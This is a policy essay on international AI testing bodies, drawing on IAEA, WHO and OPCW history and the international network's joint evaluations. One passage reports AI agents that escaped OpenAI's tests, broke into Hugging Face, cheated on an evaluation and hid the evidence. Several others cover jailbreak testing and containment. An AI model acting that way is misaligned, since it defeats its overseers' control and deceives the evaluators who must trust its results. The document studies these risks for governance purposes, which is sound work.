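Abbott and Snidal (1998) argue in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations* that governments set up organisations, rather than only dealing with each other directly, because organisations offer centralisation and independence. Centralisation means that a permanent staff handles shared business more efficiently than a long series of separate deals could. Independence means that the organisation can act with some autonomy within agreed limits. AISI could provide a good deal of centralisation by opening its facilities to other countries, as Andy Burnham has offered, but it would still be a British government body.

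An independent body can supply information that rivals would not accept from each other. It can also make an action acceptable that a government would not tolerate directly from another state, which Abbott and Snidal call "laundering". For example, a government may accept loan conditions from an international lender that it would reject from a former colonial power. Similarly, a Chinese AI company might admit an international team after refusing one from CAISI, even if both teams wanted to run the same tests.

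Abbott and Snidal argue that partial independence is useful, even though powerful members can interfere with such organisations, ignore them or close them down. This explains why governments might want an international AI body, but it is not evidence that the body would work.

Governments also often choose informal groups over treaty bodies. Vabulas and Snidal (2014), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, find that states prefer them when they want speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. The G20, which has no permanent secretariat, is one such group, and Burnham hopes to reach his Manchester Compact there. An informal agreement could come sooner than a treaty, but without its own staff it would have to use findings from national institutes, which rivals would have the same reasons to doubt.

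### The search for nuclear weapons in Iraq

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier saying that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. In October most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. International inspectors had been out of the country for almost four years. The Security Council then gave Iraq a last chance to comply with its disarmament duties, and inspections resumed on 27 November. The IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons, while UNSCOM's successor, under Hans Blix, looked for the other banned weapons.

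Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, reported to the UN Security Council on 7 March 2003. According to CNN's *Transcript of ElBaradei's U.N. presentation* (2003), his inspectors had carried out 218 nuclear inspections at 141 sites in Iraq, including 21 they had not inspected before. They had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear programme. The United States had argued that Iraq wanted high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA thought the tubes were probably for rockets, as Iraq said.

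ElBaradei also dismissed documents that appeared to show Niger agreeing to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. His staff compared their format, contents and signatures with those of real letters from Niger's government and concluded, with the help of outside experts, that the documents were not authentic. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989, an error that could be spotted without satellite intelligence.

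After the invasion, an American-led team searched Iraq for more than a year. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and found no organised effort to restart it. The IAEA had therefore been right, and the American and British governments wrong, although their agencies had satellites, intercepted messages and informers that the IAEA lacked. (A British review in 2004 did defend the claim about Africa, on the grounds that it rested on other intelligence about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999.)

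More secret information does not guarantee a better answer, but the IAEA was not simply better at analysis than the national agencies. CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), written four days after ElBaradei spoke, did not dispute that the documents were false, and noted that the United States had expressed doubts about them when it gave them to the IAEA in February. The State Department's analysts had disagreed with the main assessment, and experts at the Department of Energy had doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges. Senior US officials continued to make the case for war despite these doubts within their own government. ElBaradei could report what his inspectors had found without clearing it with either government.

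The case is a poor guide to how an AI inspectorate would get access. Iraq admitted the inspectors under a Security Council resolution while a large American army gathered on its borders. ElBaradei said that Iraq had become more forthcoming in the previous three weeks, possibly because of the growing pressure. No comparable threat would get inspectors into a laboratory in California or Beijing. The inspectors also knew Iraq's nuclear sites well, because the IAEA had dismantled the earlier programme in the 1990s.

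The IAEA's correct finding in 2003 that Iraq had no nuclear programme does not prove that it would have found one had it existed. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, replied to ElBaradei that in 1991 the agency had been close to clearing Iraq when it did have a programme. He had a point, since the agency had missed that programme while visiting some of the sites involved, as World Politics Review notes. An inspectorate that always reported finding nothing would have been right in 2003 and badly wrong in 1990. The IAEA's methods had improved a great deal by 2003, but a proper test of them would also need cases in which there was something to find.

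The report did not prevent the war either. UN News' *IAEA should return to Iraq as soon as possible, Security Council told* records that the agency's conclusion was the same on 17 March, the day its inspectors left. The invasion began three days later. France, Russia and China had welcomed the inspectors' findings, but they already opposed an invasion. Governments seem to have accepted the IAEA's findings mostly when those findings supported what they already wanted.

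### Inspecting the smallpox laboratories

The World Health Organization (WHO) regularly sends inspectors into sensitive laboratories in the United States and Russia, although it has no army to enforce its inspections. After the eradication of smallpox, countries gradually destroyed or handed over their samples of variola, the virus that causes the disease. Third World Network, a campaign group, counts eleven laboratories that still had collections in November 1978. By 1983 the only official stocks were American and Soviet. They are now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at VECTOR, a research centre in Siberia.

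In 2007 the WHO's member states told it to inspect both laboratories that hold variola virus every two years and to publish the reports, with sensitive details removed. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists eight visits to Atlanta and seven to VECTOR since 2009. The inspections have continued despite serious political conflict. WHO teams went to VECTOR in October 2023 and November 2025, while Russia was at war in Ukraine. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, and WHO inspectors visited Atlanta three months later. WHO (2026) reports that they found nothing requiring immediate correction.

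WHO's (2018) report on its 2017 visit to the CDC explains how an inspection works. A team of international experts spent five days there, including a full day examining the high-security laboratory, its machinery, the virus store and an isolation hospital. Two of them were allowed into the long-term virus store. The inspectors read logbooks and accident reports, and chose a recording of staff moving samples to compare with the written procedure. They graded problems on a three-point scale, from "an improvement is advisable" to "immediate corrective action is required", and found none in the most serious grade.

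Two people from VECTOR accompanied the inspectors as observers. They could not attend the team's private discussions or hear the results, but they could see that the team was treating the American laboratory as it treated theirs. A British or American institute could hardly have arranged this visit, which took place a few months after American intelligence agencies had accused Russia of interfering in a presidential election.

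The inspectors' powers are modest. They visited while the laboratory was shut for maintenance, so they could enter areas that are hard to reach when staff are handling live virus, but they saw no practical work. They asked for a document on disinfecting the hospital's patient rooms and did not receive it. The WHO asked the CDC for a plan to deal with the remaining problems within 30 days, but took no responsibility for the laboratory's safety. The two-year inspection schedule has also slipped. More than four and a half years, partly during the pandemic, passed between the 2019 and 2023 visits to VECTOR.

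The WHO also inspects only the places it knows about. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health, near Washington. A government could also hide a stock from the inspectors deliberately.

This arrangement would suit some kinds of AI work better than others. The scientists who signed the October letter want containment standards, which inspectors could check in much the same way. They could look for routes from a test environment to the internet, read the logs and ask to see recordings without seeing a model's weights. But they would need to watch tests in progress, because that is when agents escape. An agreement would also be harder to reach. The United States and Russia each had one official laboratory to open, both run by the state, and the virus had no commercial value. AI companies have many sites and would worry about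 what competitors might learn.

### Political changes at the US centre

National institutes are exposed to domestic politics. When the Commerce Department renamed the US institute in June 2025, it also changed the institute's purpose. In *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute*, Robertson reported for The Verge that the centre would shift from general safety to national security risks, help "ensure US dominance" of AI standards, and guard American technology against foreign government regulation that the department considered unnecessary.

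An elected government is entitled to set an agency's priorities, and testing for national security risks is valuable. But a body that has to defend American technology abroad cannot be a neutral judge of it, however honest its scientists are. An international body would have no home industry to protect, though companies could still gain influence over it in other ways.

The centre's leadership changed even faster than its purpose. Collin Burns, an AI researcher, became director in April 2026 and lost the job after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed when it realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk the month before. Khanna writes that many people attribute the removal to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Concern about a conflict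 of interest would be a more respectable explanation, but officials could have checked his last employer before appointing him. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July, and the head of NIST became acting director.

The centre kept testing models throughout, so the upheaval may have harmed its reputation abroad more than its work. A foreign government that relies on its findings cannot know who will run the centre next year, or for what purpose.

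A newly elected government cannot, on its own, replace the head of an international body or rewrite its mandate. But the body's founders must choose that mandate well, because correcting a mistake may take years of negotiation. AI has changed so much since 2023 that a mandate written then would probably have needed revision by now.

### Pressure from powerful members

A powerful government can still get rid of an international official it dislikes. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director-general of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. Its members had unanimously given him a second term that ran until 2005. In early 2002 the United States accused him of bad management and asked him to resign. He refused, and a motion of no confidence failed in the organisation's executive council. The United States then secured a special conference of the member states in April,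 which voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions.

Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) calls Bustani's dismissal "one of the most traumatic episodes in arms control history". He believed the real reason for it was his attempt to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which could have led to inspections there and weakened the American case for war. The US government denied this.

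Bustani took the case to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* set aside his dismissal and awarded him damages, because letting member states dismiss an official in his position at will would destroy his independence. *The Relevance of Bustani Judgment of the Administrative Tribunal of the ILO* treats the ruling as an important support for the autonomy of international organisations. It is in law, but it came 15 months after the vote, when the OPCW already had a new director-general, and Bustani's successors could see what had happened to him.

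Bustani lasted almost five years and Burns four days. That comparison somewhat overstates the OPCW's independence, since the United States had supported Bustani for most of that time. Still, removing him took a public campaign and a vote of the member states, while the White House could remove Burns privately.

Governments can also stop paying. The United States ended its contributions to UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, in 2011 because the agency had admitted Palestine. UNESCO lost more than a fifth of its regular budget over a dispute unrelated to most of its work. When the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the WHO, the organisation cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. The largest share any country pays towards the UN's regular budget is 22%. If a member paying that share withdrew from an AI body that had AISI's original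 £60 million a year, the body would lose about £13 million a year. That would be painful but survivable, though the body might not survive losing access to that member's AI companies at the same time.

### How international organisations go wrong on their own

Some failures of international organisations originate within the organisations themselves. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, Barnett and Finnemore argue that these organisations act independently of states and sometimes defeat their own purposes. They describe five ways an organisation's internal culture can make it self-defeating.

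Rules can become more important than the goals they were meant to serve. UN officials came to treat elections as proof that a peace mission had succeeded, and held them even where they seemed likely to worsen ethnic conflict. An AI body could make the same mistake by requiring every model to pass a fixed set of tests long after those tests had stopped measuring anything dangerous.

Organisations that work in many places also tend to apply the same remedy everywhere. Critics of the International Monetary Fund say it prescribed budget cuts in the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s because it had done so in Latin America, although the Asian governments had not been overspending.

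Small exceptions can turn into normal practice. Barnett and Finnemore take this idea from a study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster and think it may explain why the UN refugee agency gradually became more willing to send people home to unsafe countries. An AI inspectorate might let one company delay an inspection for a good reason and find a few years later that every company expects a delay.

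Staff with similar training can lose touch with the world outside their organisation. One study found that the World Bank, where economists dominated, described Lesotho in a way that historians and geographers would hardly have recognised but that suited the projects the bank knew how to run. A body made up entirely of machine learning engineers might likewise see every danger as something a benchmark could measure.

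Departments can also have conflicting aims. At the refugee agency, lawyers wanted to protect refugees' right not to be sent back, while regional offices were more willing to take risks if returns helped a peace agreement or pleased member states. In an AI body, testers might want to publish a flaw that the staff who negotiate access would prefer not to disclose.

Barnett and Finnemore expect the first three problems, to some degree, in any bureaucracy, so AISI and CAISI are not immune. A vague mission, weak feedback about results and a strong professional culture make all five worse. An international AI body could easily have all three, especially if governments define its mission with a phrase as loose as "enable verification". National institutes also get little feedback about results, but each at least answers to one parliament and depends on one budget.

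Barnett and Finnemore illustrate their five mechanisms with examples that fit, but they do not measure how often organisations fail in these ways. They know of no study that has looked for the gradual normalisation of exceptions in an international organisation. They also point out that members often cause these failures by making contradictory demands, as when governments wanted the UN to protect civilians in Bosnia while remaining neutral.

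### When independence is worth the loss

To influence a government, testers have to get access, reach the right answer and be believed. Suppose that a national institute gets access to its own country's models 90% of the time, is right in 90% of those cases, and convinces a rival government in 20% of the cases it gets right. Its chance of getting the right answer accepted by the rival is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.16. These numbers are invented, like those for an international body that is right 80% of the time but convinces the rival 60% of the time. If its chance of access is *a*, it does as well as the national institute when:

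*a* × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.16

This gives *a* ≈ 0.34, so the international body could fail to get access in almost two cases out of three and still be as useful as the national institute for convincing the rival. But if the developer's own government believes its institute 90% of the time, the institute's chance is 0.73. An international body that the government believes 60% of the time could not exceed 0.48, even with guaranteed access.

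Independence therefore matters most when the audience distrusts the tester's government, for instance when states want to know whether a rival has kept a promise. It matters much less when a developer wants someone to find flaws before a release. The question should also be narrow enough for a team without state secrets to answer, as it was with the Niger documents. Such a team could check whether a data centre holds the declared number of chips, but an open-ended search for new jailbreaks would be too broad.

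The body must be able to collect evidence itself. Inspectors in Iraq could do so because of a threat of force, and inspectors at the smallpox laboratories could because both host countries accepted the same inspection. Only the second arrangement is realistic for the United States and China, so each would have to open to inspection something that the other wanted to see.

The body also needs protection from its own members. Its founders could give the director a single fixed term and allow dismissal only for stated reasons, after a hearing and by a large majority. They could cap each country's share of the budget and build a reserve large enough to replace the biggest contributor's payments for two years. They could also require regular outside reviews of whether the body's tests still measure real dangers, and let the reviewers abolish any tests that don't.

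Even a well-protected body has to persuade governments that have their own experts. Fang and Stone's *International Organizations as Policy Advisors* models this as a game in which an international organisation and a domestic expert both know more about a crisis than the government does, but neither fully shares its goals. The organisation can change the government's mind only if it disagrees with the domestic expert and takes the more moderate position. If the model applies to AI, a body whose warnings were always more alarming than the national institutes' would struggle to persuade their governments, even when it was right.

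## International AI testing and assessment so far

Governments have not yet created an international body that tests AI models, but they have tried some of the work such a body might do. The national institutes have run three rounds of joint tests since 2024, and two international groups of scientists have assessed the research on AI. These efforts had no legal power over developers and no security-cleared staff except their members', so they are the most direct evidence of what an intergovernmental body could do without the powers and staff of a national government.

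### A forum of national bodies

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began at a two-day conference in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

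The network is a forum of national bodies and the EU's AI Office, with no treaty and no secretariat of its own. Its members' staff do the work. It cannot hire testers or sign an access agreement with a developer, and a member that loses interest can stay away.

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes had already dropped the word "safety" from their own names.

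China is not a member of the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the US centre, CAISI, takes part partly to "counter authoritarian influence" and will continue to advocate for US interests. The network has more members than the partnership between AISI and CAISI, but it would therefore have much the same difficulty convincing China.

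### Three joint exercises

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a joint pilot in October and November 2024. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had released that July, on three public benchmarks: school mathematics problems, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, and questions in 14 languages. Good models already did well on the first two, but the institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test together.

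Their mathematics scores at first ranged from 89.9% in Singapore to 96.4% in the United States. The teams shared their code and records and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they had set on reply length (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Once they had removed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

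On the reading test, the American team measured the model's score at 82.7, Singapore's team at 77.5 and Britain's at 73.3. The American score was higher because the team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving the instructions it gave, not because any team had made a mistake. It was therefore closer to the model's best performance. If a treaty imposed duties on any model that scored above 80, this model would have been covered under the American result but exempt under the other two.

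Still, three teams found the reasons for their disagreements within weeks, using a public model and no classified information, which is encouraging for an international standard-setter.

Singapore led a larger exercise in February 2025 on whether models' safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore ran all the tests, and Australia and Japan each repeated them in one language. Another AI model judged the replies, and people who knew the languages then checked its judgements.

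The reviewers found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable replies only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers in 18.9% of the Japanese cases and 15% of the Telugu ones. Often a model gave a warning and then helped anyway, and the judge passed the response because of the warning. For example, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair, the model mentioned legal considerations but also explained what the test would need.

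The exercise also showed why local knowledge matters. The Canadian team, which was responsible for Cantonese, noticed that a prompt meant to test copyright violations used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping with the request would have been legal there. An international staff could catch many such errors, and so could a national institute that consulted foreign colleagues.

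The results are only indicative. Most came from a single run, few people reviewed each language, and some translations were too literal.

In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in which two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages using simulated tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% and 23%. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent could not carry them out. The pass rates therefore reflect both safety and competence, and a more capable agent might score better without being any safer.

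AISI led the other part, on hacking. It worked with Australia and the EU's AI Office to test two open models on 119 tasks from two benchmarks, changing one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference, and the models gained almost nothing from a budget above a million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). AISI later found that larger budgets do raise success rates on hacking tasks, so a standard based on the 2025 result would now underestimate what models can do.

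The United States did not take part in the agent exercise, but the work could continue because CAISI had already adapted and published the code for the hacking tasks that the testers used.

### No known test of an unreleased model

No published evidence shows that the network has jointly tested an unreleased model. Anyone could download the models in the first two exercises. The reports on the agent exercise do not name the models, one of which was closed. Seah and colleagues mention what the closed model's developer says about its languages, which suggests that the model was already on sale. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked for later published exercises and found none.

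The British and American institutes jointly tested unreleased versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024. But they got access through their own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and the other members did not take part.

There is no public sign that the network asked a developer for an unreleased model and was refused. Its record therefore does not show that companies would reject an international tester, only that nobody has yet demonstrated that they would accept one.

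### Which members ran the tests

Adan and colleagues examined what each of the ten members did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran tests in both later exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in the exercise on agents. Kenya and Canada are not known to have run a model in any of the three.

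Kenya's role grew in 2025 from reviewing replies in Kiswahili to writing ten new fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation, and the tools for them. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so the people best able to notice the errors had little control over the scoring. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, is not a member.

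Adan and colleagues call the problem a "control gap" that more money on the same terms would not close. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work. They cannot tell from their evidence whether Kenya wanted to run models. Poverty alone also does not explain the pattern, because Canada, a rich country, had a similar role.

An intergovernmental body could give its members more equal roles, at least in testing open-weight models, by owning the computers and employing the people who run the tests.

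### Agreement on methods

In February 2026 the network published eight principles. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists them. Testers should:

- decide what they want to find out before they start;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test;
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its performance in ordinary use;
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading records of what the model did;
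- report each test separately;
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists;
- state how uncertain the results are and make tests realistic;
- consider different languages and cultures.

Few testers would object to any of these, though in the pilot even good institutes differed on the third. The members left harder questions open: whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, what testers with little money should do first, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it.

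The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, around a meeting in Seoul that July. The guide is more practical than the principles. For instance, it recommends that testers use 70–80% of the questions to adjust their instructions to the model and keep the rest unseen until the final test. Testers often adjust their instructions until a model performs well, and they may exaggerate its ability if they report results on the same questions.

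The guide covers only tests in which software or another AI model grades the answers. It excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, judgements by specialists and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. It also leaves out how to design new tests and how to interpret the results. The only detailed guidance the ten members have agreed on therefore does not cover most of the work AISI is best known for.

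The members may have started with the easiest subject, which would be sensible. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), they will turn to agents next. But the document did not appear until 20 months after the network's launch, and it relies heavily on draft guidance from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. A new body without similar guidance to draw on might take longer.

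### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, commissioned an expert report on what is known about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of its advisory panel, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD. A second edition followed in February 2026, but the United States declined to back it.

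The writers assess existing research and do not test models. They can work faster partly because governments do not have to approve each line, as they do for the IPCC's summaries. For evidence about the newest models, the writers depend largely on what developers, national institutes and other testers choose to publish.

AISI, a British institute, provides the report's secretariat. China still nominated an expert to the project, perhaps because the secretariat does not decide the report's conclusions. The British government could stop funding the secretariat, but other backers could probably replace its staff more easily than they could replace AISI's access to unreleased models.

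### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly agreed to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals for three years, and no more than two may have the same nationality. Each year the panel summarises the evidence on non-military AI, but it does not recommend policies. In February 2026, 117 countries voted to appoint the members, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The members include two Americans and two Chinese.

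Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after the vote. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven subjects, including the science of AI, its economic effects, security, human rights and child safety. The panel warned that governments need evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

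The panel's next publication, a brief released on 21 September, was narrower and probably more useful. It covered the agents that had escaped from OpenAI's tests and broken into Hugging Face. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the panel concluded that the agents had pursued a goal nobody gave them, which was to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence. It also found failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring, and the response to the attack.

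The brief appeared about two months after OpenAI disclosed the incident, which shows that an international panel can respond quickly even when the United States opposes it. But the panel relied on evidence that others had gathered. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, had published the same figures in August after its own investigation. If OpenAI had kept the incident secret, the panel would have had nothing to assess.

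António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the panel with the network of institutes. Qinghua Lu, a member of the panel, has already contributed to the network's exercises on languages and agents. The panel could learn more about how models behave through a formal link, although the institutes could not share information they had promised developers to keep confidential.

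### Comparing laboratories without replacing them

The International Bureau of Weights and Measures, introduced earlier as a model for standard-setting, has only about 70 staff, and national laboratories do most of the measuring. In 1999 the directors of laboratories from 38 countries signed an arrangement to recognise each other's measurements, and the laboratories support it with tests called key comparisons.

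A committee of specialists chooses a quantity, such as mass or voltage, and one laboratory organises the comparison. The participants agree in writing on the method. The organiser measures an object, such as a metal weight, sends it round the laboratories, and measures it again when it returns to check that it has not changed. Each laboratory measures the object and reports a value and an uncertainty without seeing the others' results.

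The organiser combines the values into a reference value. One common method gives more weight to more precise measurements:

x_ref = Σ(xᵢ / uᵢ²) / Σ(1 / uᵢ²)

Here xᵢ is a laboratory's result and uᵢ its standard uncertainty, roughly the size of error it expects. Halving the uncertainty makes a result count four times as much. The organiser then calculates how far each laboratory is from the reference value:

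dᵢ = xᵢ − x_ref

If that distance is larger than the uncertainties can explain, the laboratory has probably missed a source of error. The participants review a draft, the committee approves the report, and each laboratory's deviation goes into a public database. Laboratories that did not take part can join a later regional comparison, which some of the original participants also enter to link the results.

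The same approach can be applied to the network's pilot. After corrections, the American institute had a mathematics score of 96.4% with an uncertainty of 0.5 percentage points, and the British one had 94.8% with an uncertainty of 0.6. If the two results were independent, the uncertainty of their difference would be √(0.5² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.78 points. Metrologists usually double this, which gives 1.56. The scores differed by 1.6 points, slightly more than chance would easily explain. Because both teams used the same questions, their scores should have been even closer. The difference could be due to the worked examples shown to the model, which were the same for Singapore and the United States but may have been different for Britain.

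An AI hub could send the institutes an open-weight model to test, instead of a metal weight. If an institute's results repeatedly matched the others', governments would have more reason to trust its results on an unreleased model that only it could test. The hub would borrow staff, computers and access from the institutes, and it would never need to see the developers' secrets.

Rival countries already cooperate in this way. NIST and its Chinese counterpart both took part in the first key comparison of mass after scientists redefined the kilogram in 2019. The results did not agree well enough for each country to rely on its own, so laboratories have used a consensus value since 2021. Their calm handling of the disagreement is reassuring, but the value of the kilogram does not affect competition between AI companies.

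A comparison tests an institute's competence better than its honesty, because an institute could measure the shared model carefully and still soften its report on a company from its own country. The hub also cannot be sure that an institute that tests last year's open model well will elicit the full capabilities of a new one. Key comparisons often take years from planning to publication, which is too slow for AI tests.

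Any government could withdraw its institute, and the database's entries for that country would then gradually go out of date. If the American institute left, the others could still compare themselves with each other, but the hub would lose the institute most likely to get access to new American models. A treaty like the one behind the Bureau would protect the hub's budget and staff, but it would not oblige any developer to let a national institute test a model.

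### Borrowing the British institute

Andy Burnham offered in November 2026 to let other countries use what Britain's AISI already has. The Prime Minister's Office gave no terms, so it is unclear which countries could take part, who would pay, and whether participants could choose the tests or publish the results.

Suppose Kenya wanted to know whether an unreleased American model gives dangerous advice in Kiswahili. Kenyan specialists could write the questions, AISI could run them, and the specialists could judge the replies. Kenya would then have an answer before release, which the network is not known to have ever provided. But somebody else would still control the model and the computers, as Adan and colleagues describe.

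Such an arrangement could end if Britain withdrew the staff or money, if the developer refused to let foreigners see the replies, or if the US government asked the developer to keep the model from AISI, as it did in September. Kenya would have no agreement of its own with the developer.

Less ambitious forms of the offer would be safer. AISI could train foreign testers, lend them its simulated networks or test open-weight models with them, and only Britain could withdraw that help. If the British government wants partners to rely on the help, it could sign multi-year agreements with long notice periods and let the partners publish their own conclusions. Even then, this would suit Britain's friends better than China, which would be unlikely to reveal its concerns about a model to an institute with links to GCHQ.

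### Sharing what the institutes learn

Other governments might not need to take part in the tests if the institutes that ran them shared the results. In *Which Information Should the UK and US AISI Share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025), Lara Thurnherr argues that both institutes would benefit from sharing some information. She sorts information, from testing standards to results from unreleased models, into what they should share, withhold, or decide on case by case. She expects the right decision to change with circumstances.

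In a 2026 paper for the network, summarised by UK AISI, the Canadian institute similarly argued that testers should be open about their purpose and methods but withhold the details of jailbreaks and sensitive test data on weapons and hacking.

This design uses the institutes' knowledge without requiring anyone to share access. Members would learn most from the flaws in a model about to be released, but these are the hardest to pass on because the developer has usually shown them to the institute in confidence. Either government could also stop sharing at any time, much as the US government reportedly halted CAISI's publications in June 2026.

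Members can keep what they have already received. The agent exercise used American hacking tasks without American testers, and any institute with a copy of Inspect, AISI's testing software, could keep using it if Britain left the network. A promise of early warnings about unreleased models would be worth much less without an agreement to back it. The companies would have to accept in advance that their results could go to other members, perhaps with technical details removed, and the US government would have to tolerate the sharing.
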